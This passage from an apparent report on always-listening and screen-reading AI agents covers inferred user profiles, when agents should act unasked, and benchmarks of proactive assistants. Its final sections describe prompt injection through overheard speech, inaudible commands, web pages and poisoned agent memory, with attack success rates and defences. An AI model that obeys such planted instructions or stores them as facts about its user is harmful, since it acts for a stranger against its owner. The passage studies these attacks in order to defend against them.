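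In 2023, the American broadcaster Cox Media Group (CMG) began offering small businesses the kind of monitoring that Pan and colleagues had failed to find. It said the service, called "Active Listening", used artificial intelligence to pick out likely customers from conversations near their phones, televisions and smart speakers. In its complaint, *In the Matter of CMG Media Corporation* (2026), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, quotes a line from the sales material: "Creepy? Sure. Great for marketing? Definitely." Sales staff asked businesses where they wanted the company to listen, and named Amazon, Google and Samsung among 570 supposed sources of data.

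According to the FTC, the service used no voice data. CMG bought lists of email addresses from data brokers and resold them at a large markup, and most of the people listed did not live near the businesses that paid. Willison (2026), a technology blogger, guesses that the marketing team wanted an impressive name for ordinary targeted advertising and then took the metaphor too far.

CMG agreed to pay $880,000, and two smaller firms involved in the service agreed to pay $25,000 each, for the businesses that bought the lists. The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026) reports that the order generally lasts 20 years. It also reports that CMG admitted no wrongdoing and blamed material from a supplier. The company had told doubtful customers that people consented to the listening when they accepted an app's terms. The FTC rejected this and said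 a service that really used voice data from people's homes without adequate consent would have broken the law.

### Profiles from a screen

An agent that can read a whole screen has much more information about its user than a list of Alexa skills provides. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that takes in screenshots, emails or other material and writes statements about the user, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. If a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the software might record with confidence 1.0 that the user is invited, and with confidence 0.4 that the user needs to buy or rent a suit. Later evidence can raise or lower these figures. The software keeps statements whose confidence falls to zero but hides them from ordinary searches.

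The researchers tested the system on the last 200 emails of each of 18 people, who judged 76% of its statements about them correct. They then ran it for five days on the computers of five people, who judged 79% correct. Some statements were easy to infer, such as the name of someone's employer. Others were harder, such as that one participant was unhappy at work and that another might be stressed by unread messages. Both participants agreed. One of the 18 said one statement was "not wrong per se" but felt weird to see in writing.

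The confidence figures were less impressive. The researchers scored them by the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the truth, counting a correct statement as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so a lower score is better. A system that always stated 0.5 would score 0.25. This one scored 0.17 on email but 0.28 on screens, mostly because it gave low confidence to correct statements. An insurer that drew on twenty such statements about the woman in the kitchen could expect four or five to be wrong, and could not rely on the confidence figures to identify them.

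Predicting behaviour is harder than describing a person. In *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction*, Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues (2026) trained models on a month of phone use by 20 people, about 1,800 hours of screen time, to predict what each would do next. Another language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person actually did. Only 17.1% scored 0.5 or more, rising to 26% among the predictions the system was most confident about. That is notable when the possible next actions run into the thousands, but most of the predictions a buyer received would be wrong.

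The 2025 system also includes a filter based on contextual integrity. Before the system adds anything to the profile, the filter checks the type of information, whom it concerns and who would receive it to determine whether it belongs there. The filter is meant to let through an email about a conference and block a banking password. In the email test, participants flagged seven of 180 statements as violating their privacy. One participant, who flagged two, was surprised to see friends named. Another, who flagged three, had been assigned interests that came from a phishing email.

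In the five-day test, the filter allowed statements on sensitive topics because one participant had looked at those topics and discussed them with other people. The participant was uncomfortable with this and thought the filter should be stricter than a person's behaviour implies. That seems right, since telling a friend something is not permission to tell a machine. The filter also checks only what enters the profile, but the outcome in the kitchen example depends on what happens after that.

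The study raises a further doubt about contextual integrity. Some participants were wary at first but soon forgot that the software was running. If norms follow habit, a maker could make almost any use acceptable by waiting. But under Nissenbaum's theory, a flow is also judged by whether it serves the purposes and values of its setting. One purpose of a home is surely that people can mention a symptom to a spouse without being penalized for it later. By that reasoning, the insurer's score would still be wrong even if everyone had got used to it.

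### Limiting the purpose

The main rule proposed for inference is a purpose limit, which bars using information gathered for one purpose for an unrelated one. European data protection law contains such a rule, and older privacy principles in the United States also call for organisations to specify their purposes. If the kitchen agent's stated purpose is to help the household remember things, it may remind the woman to ring the doctor, but it may not pass her remark to an advertiser or an insurer. The rule covers labels and profiles as well as recordings, so it fills the gap left by storage limits.

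Judging by a product's main purpose works best when the product does one thing. Pan and colleagues used a version of this test to decide what counted as a leak, asking among other things whether a transfer served the app's main purpose. An image-search app has to upload the image, but a delivery app doesn't need to film its customers. Photo editors were less clear. The researchers counted their uploads as unexpected because phones can edit photos without a server, but a developer could fairly answer that its app did the editing on its servers.

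A general-purpose model has no main purpose to compare a use with. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues put no limit on the kinds of statement their software can make, and designed it so that any application can query the result. In their demonstrations, they used the same profile to sort the first author's notifications, advise against a film because a deadline was close, and note that the author was putting a paper ahead of exercise. "Helping the user" covers all of these uses, and could be stretched to cover the heart-rate monitor too.

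A strict limit would also remove much of what people liked. One participant's favourite suggestion was a plan for moving house, which combined a roommate's identity, a budget, a moving date and the participant's worries about the move. Nobody could have listed that combination in advance as a permitted purpose. Two of the five participants wanted to keep the software after the study.

One reply is to keep the profile broad but tie each use of it to a purpose, so that an application gets only the narrowest answer it needs. A film recommender, for example, could learn that tonight is a bad time without learning why. The researchers make a related recommendation, that any outside access should be controlled and audited. However, an application that made a hundred queries a week could still rebuild much of the profile from narrow answers.

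Another reply is to list forbidden uses, such as advertising, insurance, credit and hiring. This list is easier to write and understand than a list of permitted uses, but it allows each new harmful use until somebody adds it. The two replies work better together, with narrow answers to ordinary requests and a ban on the uses most likely to hurt the person described.

The maker has to state the limit precisely enough for someone to notice a breach. The FTC could pursue CMG because it had made specific claims about voice data, and the order now forbids it to misrepresent whether it collects or uses such data. A promise to use kitchen conversations only for reminders is similarly specific, but a promise to "improve your experience" rules out almost nothing.

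OpenAI intended Chronicle to help Codex understand what a user was working on and learn the user's tools and habits, but the screenshots also captured whatever else was on the display. OpenAI advised users to pause Chronicle before meetings and before viewing anything sensitive that they did not want Codex to use, so users had to keep that material out themselves each time.

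## When an agent acts without being asked

Pausing Chronicle before a meeting keeps the meeting out of its notes, but doesn't limit what an agent may do with existing notes. If the agent in the earlier example hears its user promise a colleague some figures by Friday, it could draft the email, remind the user on Thursday, block out an hour in the calendar, or find the figures and send them itself. Each of these would be a proactive action, which is any suggestion, preparation or external step that an agent starts without being asked.

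### Four degrees of action

Silent preparation, such as drafting an email, is the mildest form of unrequested action. Permission to listen covers it up to a point, since someone who switches on an agent that listens in order to help presumably expects it to do some work with what it hears. But preparation can have effects the user doesn't notice. If two friends mention a restaurant, the agent has to send a query to another company to check its opening hours, and a draft that is never used still adds another record of a private conversation.

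A user can ignore an agent's suggestions. Whether permission to listen also covers making suggestions depends on why the user thought the agent was listening. Someone who uses an AI notetaker, for example, has asked for summaries and may not want advice. If the agent makes a suggestion aloud, anyone nearby can hear it too.

The agent can also make changes that the user can undo, such as adding a calendar entry, silencing a phone or turning down the heating. But the user has to notice them in time. Colleagues may already have seen the entry in a shared calendar and assumed the user is busy, or the user may have missed a call from a child's school while the phone was silenced. Permission to listen lets the agent learn about the user's day but does not cover changes like these.

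The last degree is a step that reaches other people or spends money, such as sending the figures or booking a table. The user may be unable to undo it, and others bear some of the harm if it is wrong. A secretary who sits in on a meeting has permission to hear it, but that doesn't allow her to sign a contract discussed there. If she hears that another meeting is planned, she can book a room for it because booking rooms is part of her job. A user can give an agent similar authority, for instance by telling it to accept any invitation from a particular colleague. Giving that instruction counts as calling on the agent for that task, much like setting a schedule.

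### When a guess is good enough

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. Its example is LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read each email its user opened and estimated the chance that the user would want to schedule a meeting. LookOut learned to make this estimate from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. If the chance was high enough, it opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct.

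His rule is a more general form of the threshold for waking a smart speaker. Let p be the probability that the user wants help, B what a right intervention gains and C what a wrong one costs, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile only when

pB > (1 − p)C, or p > C / (B + C).

Horvitz assigned a separate value to each of the four outcomes (acting or waiting, with help wanted or unwanted), but the threshold for acting depends only on B, how much better acting is than waiting when help is wanted, and C, how much worse it is when help is unwanted. If a wrong intervention does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, then B = 1, C = 9 and the threshold is a 90% probability that help is wanted.

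The rule makes the four degrees of action easier to compare. The costs in this table are illustrative, and B is always 1.

| Action | Cost of a wrong one (C) | Chance that help is wanted must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Silent preparation | 0.05 | 5% |
| Suggestion | 0.5 | 33% |
| Reversible change | 2 | 67% |
| Message, booking or purchase | 9 | 90% |

The threshold for acting also depends on the user's situation. According to Horvitz, it is higher when the user is concentrating deeply on something else, because an unwanted action does more harm then, and lower when the user is in a hurry, because going without help does more harm. LookOut waited a few seconds before offering help, and longer after long messages, because people wanted time to read them first.

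An agent that is unsure can also ask. A question usually does less harm than an unwanted action but helps less than a wanted one, so the agent needs two thresholds, one for asking and a higher one for acting without asking. Suppose that, in the 90% case, a question gains 0.8 if the user wants the help and loses 0.2 if not. Asking is then better than staying silent when the probability that the user wants the help exceeds 20%, and acting without asking is better than asking only above about 98%. When questions bother the user little, an agent should almost never send a message or spend money on a guess. LookOut asked through an animated character, which made an apologetic gesture and disappeared if the user did not answer.

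The rule depends on accurate inputs. An agent with confidence figures as poor as those of the profile-building software would often misjudge whether it had reached the threshold for acting. The choice of B and C matters as much. LookOut let its users set these values or set the thresholds directly. A company that earns money when its agent books something has a reason to set C too low. The rule also counts only the user's expected value, so it leaves out the harm to a colleague who receives the wrong figures unless somebody adds that harm to C.

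### The effect of rarity

Like a wake-word detector, a proactive agent has to detect rare events, so even a low false-alarm rate can make most of its interventions wrong. Suppose an agent could step in at 200 moments in a day, but help is needed at only 5 of them. If it catches 90% of those 5 and wrongly reacts to 5% of the other 195, it will average 4.5 right interventions and 9.75 wrong ones, so only 32% will be right.

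If a wrong intervention does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the total harm is nearly twenty times the total benefit. Even for suggestions, with the harm given in the table, the total harm slightly exceeds the benefit. For 90% of its interventions to be right while it still catches 4.5 needs a day, the agent could make only one wrong intervention every two days. It would have to react to one quiet moment in 390, instead of the current one in 20.

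The other way to improve the ratio is to accept more missed needs. An agent that caught only 2 of the 5 needs, and reacted to one quiet moment in a thousand, would be right 91% of the times it acted and would act by mistake about once every five days. Users might prefer this agent, because a missed need usually leaves them no worse off than having no agent, and they can still ask for help.

### Early tests on language models

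*Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the first tests of language models that had to decide when to offer help. The test used 233 real events from software that recorded people's typing, mouse movements, browsing and other computer activity. After each event, a model could propose a task or stay silent. A second model, trained on human annotators' judgements, predicted whether a user would have accepted the proposal.

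The models offered help almost constantly. GPT-4o caught 98% of the user's needs (its recall), but only 48% of its offers were acceptable. For GPT-4o-mini, 35% were acceptable, and it offered help even when the user had merely switched between programs. The better of two small models trained for the study on 6,790 simulated events had the study's highest F1 score, a measure that combines recall with the share of offers that are right. It scored 66.47%, but half its offers were still unwanted.

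Letting GPT-4o propose up to three tasks raised its share of acceptable offers from 48% to 64%. However, a set of tasks counted as acceptable if the user would have wanted any one of them, so part of the gain came from showing the user more options. The study's "false-alarm" rate is the share of offers that were unwanted, whereas the rarity calculation requires the share of quiet moments that the agent interrupted.

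In *ContextAgent*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied the problem on wearables instead of the desktop. People wrote 200 descriptions of what someone wearing smart glasses and earphones would see and hear in everyday situations, and language models expanded the set to 1,000. The agent scored each situation from 1 to 5 for how much it called for help, and acted on a score of 3 or more. The best version judged 89.4% of the test situations correctly, offered unwanted help in 9.1%, and missed a need in 1.3%. These percentages are of all the test situations, so the agent must have interrupted more than 9.1% of the situations that called for no help.

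Once the score reached 3, ContextAgent automatically ran the tools it had chosen, which could include a bus timetable, a weather forecast or a ride-booking app such as Uber. Horvitz's rule would set different thresholds for these tools, because an unwanted bus lookup does almost no harm, while an unrequested car costs money and wastes a driver's time.

The same team then built a similar agent into smart glasses that worked with a phone (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *ProAgent*). To save power, the camera took a picture once a minute, or every five seconds when the wearer was moving or near somewhere like a shop or a station. Twenty volunteers recorded 92 hours of daily life in five cities, then marked the periods in which they would have accepted help. These periods lasted 2.8 minutes on average, which gives an agent some time to wait for a good moment. ProAgent's timing was up to 27.7%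 more accurate than that of other designs, with up to 20.5% fewer false detections.

The agent's mistakes included comparing prices for cheap groceries when the wearer cared only about the price of electronics, and giving bus times at stops the wearer was just walking past. In both cases it recognised the scene correctly but misjudged what the wearer wanted. Learning from the wearer's spoken complaints reduced such errors, as did checking whether the wearer was paying attention to the subject of the advice and filtering out repeated advice. Without these controls, the number of reminders nearly doubled, which a user would notice, but the overall score for timing hardly changed.

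In a follow-up survey of the same 20 people, 75% said the help was not intrusive and 85% were willing to use the system in daily life. Their average age was 24, and 90% had never used a proactive assistant, so some of the enthusiasm may come from novelty. They preferred concrete information, such as an arrival time, to being asked whether they needed help. Asking first, Horvitz's middle option, is therefore more of a burden than it seems, at least for low-stakes help. But an arrival time is only a suggestion, so their preference is weak evidence about whether an agent should ask before it buys a ticket.

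### Screens and continuous audio in 2026

Work in 2026 has relied more on real behaviour and paid more attention to when an agent should stay silent. For *ProAgentBench*, a project unrelated to the smart glasses, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) collected 28,528 events from more than 500 hours of screen use, mostly by students. They assumed that people needed help when they turned to an AI model, and made the test hard by including similar moments when people had not done so. Most of the six models caught most of the needs, but only about 50% to 60% of their interventions were right. Even the best model correctly guessed the kind of help the person wanted less than 40% of the time.

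A small Llama model judged 57.3% of the moments correctly before training, 62.1% after training on simulated examples and 74.0% after training on 741 real ones. Real people ask for help in bursts with long gaps between them, while simulated users spread their requests much more evenly. The most useful training material is a detailed record of what people did on their screens, which raises privacy concerns.

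*PIRA-Bench* (Chai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 sequences of screenshots, some of which show only aimless browsing, during which the agent must propose nothing. An agent's score for restraint is 1 / (1 + ln(1 + n)), where n is the average number of proposals it makes on such sequences. An average of one needless proposal per sequence cuts the score from 1 to 0.59, but going from two to three cuts it only from 0.48 to 0.42. The formula suits the first interruption of the day better than the tenth, because a real user might switch the agent off by then.

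The trade-off between catching needs and staying quiet is just as clear with sound. *From Reactive to Proactive* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) tested voice models on 1,182 synthetic recordings, mostly conversations. In one task, the models had to notice an unspoken need and offer to act on it. A version of Qwen3-Omni that reasons before answering interrupted only 2.8% of the recordings that called for nothing, but missed 42% of those that called for help. On the day of 200 moments, it would make about 2.9 right interventions and 5.5 wrong ones, so again about a third would be right. This was among the better results in the study. Step-Audio-R1 without reasoning interrupted 93% of the recordings that called for nothing.

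In another task, users named a sound in advance, such as an alarm, and the model had to stay silent until it occurred. The researchers tested three models with and without reasoning. Reasoning made all three worse at staying silent, raising their rates of needless intervention from 11–40% to 53–68%. For recognizing smoke alarms, a small detector that tests for one fixed pattern still looks like the better tool.

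The newest test, *ProactiveAudioBench* (December 2026), supports a similar point on a larger scale. It contains 1,999 requests to listen for something, such as a particular speaker, a mispronounced word or the fourth occurrence of a sound. In about half of them, the event never happens or happens too few times, and the right response is silence. Every notification the test calls for has been requested, so permission is not in question, but the models still performed badly. The best of the 13 set-ups in the main results fully carried out 35.1% of the requests that required a notification, with every notification on time and no extra ones.

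One experiment in the study suggests why. The researchers gave four models the same audio twice, once with a factual question and once with the original listening request. The models were more accurate on the factual question in 15 of 16 comparisons. In 11 of 12 cases, one model, Seed 2.0 Lite, correctly judged that a sound had not yet occurred the requested number of times, but announced it anyway when it had the listening request.

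The next table takes one of the strongest models from each of three studies and applies its error rates to the day when 5 of 200 moments call for help. "Quiet" moments call for no response.

| Study and model | Needs caught | Quiet moments interrupted | Interventions right in the test | Interventions right if 5 in 200 moments call for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues: DeepSeek-V3.2, screens | 81% | 52% | 61% | 4% |
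| Xu and colleagues: Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, all tasks | 74% | 17% | 81% | 10% |
| *ProactiveAudioBench*: Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, audio | 46% | 25% | 46% | 5% |

The 52% and the 81% in the fourth column follow from the other reported scores. The last column is too pessimistic for ordinary life, because the tests include many quiet moments that closely resemble moments of need and are harder to judge than an empty kitchen. But it shows why a score from a test in which half the cases call for help poorly predicts how an agent will perform over a day at home. The typical recording in *ProactiveAudioBench* lasts 52.5 seconds, and a sixteen-hour day contains about 1,100 stretches of that length. Even if the model in the table had a false-alarm rate a hundred times lower at home than in the test, it would raise two or three false alarms a day.

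Developers are meanwhile working on the later steps. *Act2Intention* (2026) describes a phone agent meant to infer what its user intends, predict the next intention and carry it out. *Perceive Before Reasoning* (2026) puts a lightweight filter, similar to a smart speaker's wake-word detector, in front of a larger model that can override it. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026) scores whether an agent withdraws after a person declines an offer, which LookOut already did in 1999.

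### Permission at the moment of use

If an agent's guesses are unreliable, it could ask the user each time. *Runtime Permissions for Privacy in Proactive Intelligent Assistants* (Malkin, Wagner and Egelman, 2022) tested how people would react to this. In the study, 23 pairs of people who knew each other talked over a video call about cooking dinner, a weekend and a holiday. A screen showed suggestions that seemed to come from an assistant, but a researcher was listening, searching the web and pasting in the results, usually 5 to 25 seconds late.

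In the researchers' design, apps could hear everything but had no connection to the outside world. To look something up, an app had to ask to send out a particular piece of speech. If someone wondered whether it was warm in Hawaii, the weather app would ask to share the word "Hawaii". Each pair tried three versions:

- The assistant asked every time.
- The assistant let people set rules, such as always allowing the weather app to use locations.
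- The assistant asked once or twice and then appeared to have learned what they would allow.

In each session, an app unrelated to the conversation, such as one for celebrity gossip or bedtime stories, also requested the last thing someone had said.

Most participants were excited about the assistant and wanted control over their data and its actions. But they generally cared more about avoiding interruptions than about detailed control over what it heard. People who want few questions may approve a broad rule to avoid being asked. Felt and colleagues, whose work Malkin and colleagues cite, found that only 17% of smartphone users paid attention to the permissions an app requested at installation. But when requests are frequent, people get used to approving them.

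The study is a limited guide to real homes. Sessions lasted 5 or 10 minutes, participants knew they were in a study, and the design assumed they trusted the company running the assistant with all their speech. The requests were also for information, and permission to share the word "Hawaii" with a weather service does not extend to booking a flight there.

The findings still suggest when questions are most useful. An assistant that asked before each of the 14 interventions in the rarity example would ask its user about ten needless questions a day. It would ask far less often if it prepared things silently, put suggestions where the user could ignore them, and asked only before spending money or contacting someone. The user would then have more reason to read each question. The question should also state the whole step, including the recipient and the amount. "Send these figures to Priya?"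 is much easier to judge than a request for access to email.

### The rule of no outward effect

A much stricter approach forbids the agent from having any outward effect until somebody calls on it. Before then, it may not speak, send notifications or messages, change settings or spend money.

The main attraction of a rule against acting without being asked is that everyone in the house can understand it. The agent doesn't have to estimate what the user wants or how bad a mistake would be, and if it follows the rule it makes no wrong interventions, however rarely an intervention is warranted. The rule is also fairly easy to test. A tester can play hours of conversation to a device and watch for anything it does, and a single unrequested message proves a breach. Showing that an agent was wrong to set its threshold for acting at 85% would take many observations and an argument about how bad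 different mistakes are.

But suppose a household has one real fire in ten years, and an agent that listens for smoke alarms gives one false alert a month. Only one alert in 121, less than 1%, is real, so the strict rule would silence the agent. If a real warning does a thousand times as much good as a false one does harm, though, Horvitz's threshold is about 0.1%, and the agent should keep sounding the alert. A sleeping family would surely prefer a false alert every month to no warning of the fire.

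A defender of the rule can reply that an owner who switches on smoke-alarm detection has already called on the agent for that purpose. The reply works only if the owner has chosen both what the agent listens for and what it does in response, as with the sound detection on some Echo models. If switching on "helpful suggestions" also counted as calling for every later suggestion, the rule would forbid almost nothing. The reply also doesn't help people who never found the setting, some of whom may need it most. Makers could publish a short list of emergencies in which the agent may warn the people in the house without a request. Phoning the fire brigade on a guess would have to meet a much higher standard, because it would burden strangers.

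Like the effect definition of standby, the rule permits hidden preparation. An agent could transcribe a family all day and compile a profile of each member without breaking the rule. It could save up actions and carry them out at the next wake word, so that a question about the weather would also trigger three emails. The principle that a call covers only the task it names would rule out the emails but not the profiles.

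Extending "outward" to include sending data off the device would catch some of this preparation, but it would also forbid Siri Recap's use of Apple's servers and still allow a profile that never left the house. Limits on what an agent may keep and infer deal with preparation more directly and leave the rule about effects simple enough to test. If a maker promises only that its agent will do nothing until somebody calls on it, that promise covers noise and interruptions, but the agent may still be taking notes.

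## Commands hidden in what the agent overhears

An agent that takes notes in standby may also note down a stranger's instructions. A smart speaker's microphone picks up guests, neighbours and the television, and a screen-memory tool reads any web page or incoming email on the display. The people who produce this material can't access the owner's calendar, email account or saved payment card, but they may be able to steer an agent that can. Security researchers call this method prompt injection. An attacker puts text or speech into an agent's input, and the agent wrongly treats it as an instruction.

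Language models are vulnerable to commands hidden in overheard speech because the owner's request, the text of a web page and a remark from the next room all reach them in much the same form. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work from sound, states that hearing speech does not establish who spoke, whether the speaker was addressing the agent, or whether the speaker is allowed to give it commands.

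Voice models often misjudge whether someone is addressing them and who can approve an action, even when nobody is attacking them. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on short recorded scenes with several speakers. In English scenes cut off before anyone had addressed the assistant, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered anyway in 21.5% of cases and GPT Realtime 2.1 in 28.1%. All but one of the open-weight set-ups did so in at least 66%. In other scenes, somebody asked for an action that only another person could approve, and Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 76% of these correctly.

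An agent in active use can also follow an injected instruction, for instance when its owner asks for a summary of a malicious web page. But the owner chose that page and will read the summary. In standby, nobody chose the input and nobody is watching for an odd reply, so an attacker only has to get a command within earshot or onto the screen. If the agent stores what it took in, an instruction from Monday can affect a task on Friday, when the owner has no reason to connect the two.

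### Television adverts and inaudible commands

In April 2017, Burger King broadcast an advert in which an actor said the wake word for Google's assistant and asked what a Whopper was. Google Home speakers in viewers' living rooms correctly detected the wake word and read out the Wikipedia entry, which pranksters had begun to edit. Within hours, Google stopped its speakers from responding to the advert.

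Researchers meanwhile looked for commands that people nearby would not notice. In 2016, a team from Georgetown University and the University of California, Berkeley, distorted spoken commands so that phones still recognised them but people heard mostly noise. In 2017, DolphinAttack used ultrasound, which microphones can pick up but people can't hear. In 2019, researchers in Japan and Michigan sent commands by shining a laser at a device's microphone, in one test from 110 metres away.

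These attacks had to wake the device first and could then use only its fixed set of functions, although those could include opening a smart lock. A notetaker that interprets all speech doesn't need to be woken, and an agent with a language model and an email account can do far more on a stranger's behalf.

### Speech that only the agent notices

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, played a second voice over a user's request. They wrote 200 pairs of genuine and malicious requests and disguised the malicious ones in ten ways. They then tested eleven models in a simulation. On average, the models followed the malicious request 49% of the time. Ultrasound worked in 82% of cases and a foreign language in 72%, but whispering worked in only 6%.

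Gemini 3 Pro was the easiest model to hijack, at 69%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite the hardest, at 27%. However, Flash-Lite carried out only 42% of genuine requests without an attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro, so its resistance may partly reflect weaker understanding. A model that can pick out its owner's voice in a noisy room can also pick out an attacker's, so better models will not necessarily be safer against this kind of attack.

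The attacks also had some success through the air, including at distances of 2 to 5 metres, and on a commercial phone, the Doubao AI Smartphone. They cut the models' success on the genuine requests from 76% to 25%, which an owner might notice. An owner whose agent was in standby would have made no request, so there would be no failed request to notice. The attacker would also have all day, whereas Liu and colleagues had to fit the malicious speech into the short time the user was talking.

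An attacker can also hide an instruction in a recording, such as a piece of music or someone's contribution to an online meeting. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes recordings altered so slightly that they still sounded natural. Across 13 models, average success ranged from 79% to 96%, depending on what the attackers wanted the model to do. Making the recordings required access to a model's internal workings, but many developers publish their models. Recordings that worked on published models also made commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral misuse their tools in 41% to 65% of attempts.

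The attack worked less often in longer recordings. On the smallest model, a 15-second altered passage succeeded 97% of the time in a one-minute clip but 58% of the time in a ten-minute one. Lengthening the passage to 30 seconds raised the rate to 89%. A day of ordinary talk would weaken an attack much more, although an attacker whose video or song played repeatedly would get more than one chance. The attack on the commercial agents also supplied the audio as files, and it might work less well if a loudspeaker played the recording across a room.

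### From a web page to a later task

OpenAI warned users that Chronicle increased the risk of prompt injection from screen content. The company said that if a user browsed a site containing malicious instructions for agents, Codex might follow them. With Chronicle, such an instruction could do harm when a background session reads the screen, and again when a later session reads the resulting memory.

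Suppose a programmer opens a forum page where somebody has planted a claim, aimed at AI agents, that the programmer always uploads finished files to a particular address. The programmer scrolls past without reading it, but Chronicle can see the screen.

Agents often follow malicious instructions displayed on web pages. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested this with 306 cases across five kinds of platform, and the attacks succeeded up to 51% of the time against agents that operate a whole computer and up to 100% of the time against agents that operate a browser. Those agents were carrying out a task, whereas Chronicle's background session only summarises selected screenshots. It might never receive the forum page, or it might correctly record that the programmer had visited a page with suspicious text. The danger is that it instead records the planted claim as one of the programmer's habits.

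Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured how often this kind of mistake happens, using documents instead of screenshots. They hid false claims about the user in news articles, legal filings, code and other material, then checked whether six models stored them. Some of the claims were meant to change how the agent later used its tools. When the models managed their own memory, they stored this type of claim in 6.5% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 97% (GPT-5.4) of cases.

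A stored claim has no effect until the agent retrieves it. In the forum example, that might happen a week later, when the programmer asks Codex to export a report. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested this stage, using a separate program to choose which memories to retrieve. When the new task was related to the false memory, the program retrieved the memory in 94% to 98% of cases, and the models then acted on it in 60% to 89%. When the task was unrelated, the program retrieved the memory in 13% to 18% of cases.

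An attack succeeds only if the agent completes all these steps, so the rates multiply. With a separate program also writing the memories, 61.5% of the false claims aimed at GPT-5.4 went into storage. For a related task, the program retrieved 98% of these and the model acted on 83% of those retrieved:

0.615 × 0.98 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50

About half of the attacks would therefore succeed when the task is related to the false memory, compared with about 1% when it is unrelated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 5.5% of the claims in this set-up, so about 3% of attacks on it would succeed on related tasks. Attacks work best when the false memory is about something the victim does often.

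Computer History, which replaced Chronicle, should pick up less of a page's text, but it can read video titles and live captions, which other people write.

### How long a false memory lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tracked one planted instruction through a long series of tasks. The agent encountered the instruction only in its first task, then did ordinary work using one of five memory systems. When the researchers tailored the instruction to the memory system, it affected 9% to 46% of later tasks in the same field, such as banking or travel. Sometimes the agent acted on the instruction and recorded what it had done, which created a second memory that supported the first.

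The effect was weaker when the agent's memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. The instruction then affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. Letta, which had been among the most affected memory systems, was not affected at all. With another system, Memora, the agent still obeyed the instruction at least once in 45% of the runs. A household's agent would soon have far more than 50 conversations in memory, so tests that begin with an empty memory probably overstate the danger. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an earlier study, which had reported that over 95% of its false memories were stored, and describes that study's settings as largely idealised.

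### What changes when nobody is watching

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, wakes up at intervals to check email, news or messages for its owner. If it finds nothing urgent, the owner sees nothing. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent agents of this kind a single malicious email and compared these background checks with checks the user asked for. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent stored a false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it.

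| Model | Success in a background check | Success when the user asked |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 91% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 71% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 79% | 21% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 75% | 43% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 48% |

Every model did worse in the background, where the average attack success rate rose from 56% to 81%. For most models, the user's presence hardly changed whether the agent stored the false memory, and mainly affected whether its replies revealed the attack. MiniMax-M2.5 stored the false memory in 98% of the cases where the user had asked, but it tended to show its reasoning in its replies, which exposed the attack.

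In an earlier study of OpenClaw, the same team found that an attacker doesn't need to give any instruction (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*). They built a copy of a social network for AI agents and posted false claims there, such as a recommendation for a software version with a known security flaw. The agent read the posts during its background checks but saved nothing unless the user asked it to. If the user later asked it to "jot down anything interesting from today", it saved the false claim in 27% of cases. If the user told it to review the whole session and save useful findings, it saved the claim in 91%, and the claim then misled it in a fresh session in 76%.

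These figures come from one small model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw, whose developers have since discussed a partial fix, but the underlying weakness is more general. A person who asks an agent to search the web usually gets a link and can judge the source. But an agent can repeat a claim it absorbed in the background without giving the source, as though it had always known the claim. Zhang and colleagues call this source laundering.

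### Recognising the owner's voice

An agent that obeyed only its owner's voice would ignore the television, the neighbours and most strangers. Liu and colleagues built a similar defence that doesn't store anyone's voice in advance, because a device may serve several people. Their software separates overlapping voices, checks whether they belong to different people, and blocks the request if the second voice seems to be giving a meaningful command. It cut the average success rate of their ten attacks from 49% to 14%, although ultrasound commands still worked in 34% of cases and foreign speech in 29%.

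The software also wrongly blocked some genuine requests: at most 1.5% against the background noise of a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in a small meeting room where several people were talking. A family dinner is probably more like the meeting room.

Storing the owner's voiceprint would help the agent tell the owner from a guest, but it would also shut guests out, and a recording or a cloned voice might fool it. An agent that listens to only one person also hears only one side of a conversation. *Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Basu and Ranganathan, 2026) proposes an assistant that captures only its owner's speech and asks the other person's assistant for any context it lacks, but this adds a new channel that somebody has to secure. Voice recognition also doesn't protect against commands that appear on a screen.

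### Treating everything overheard as data

A maker can tell the agent to treat overheard speech and captured text as information about the world, never as instructions to follow. Pulipaka and colleagues tried this in several forms. In one, software put markers around outside material and added a strict reminder not to form memories from it. In another, an automated process repeatedly rewrote a warning to make it more effective. They then let their attack adapt to that warning. The table shows how often each model stored false claims meant to influence its later actions.

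| Model | No defence | Marked as untrusted | Optimised warning | Optimised warning, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 70% | 0% | 1% |
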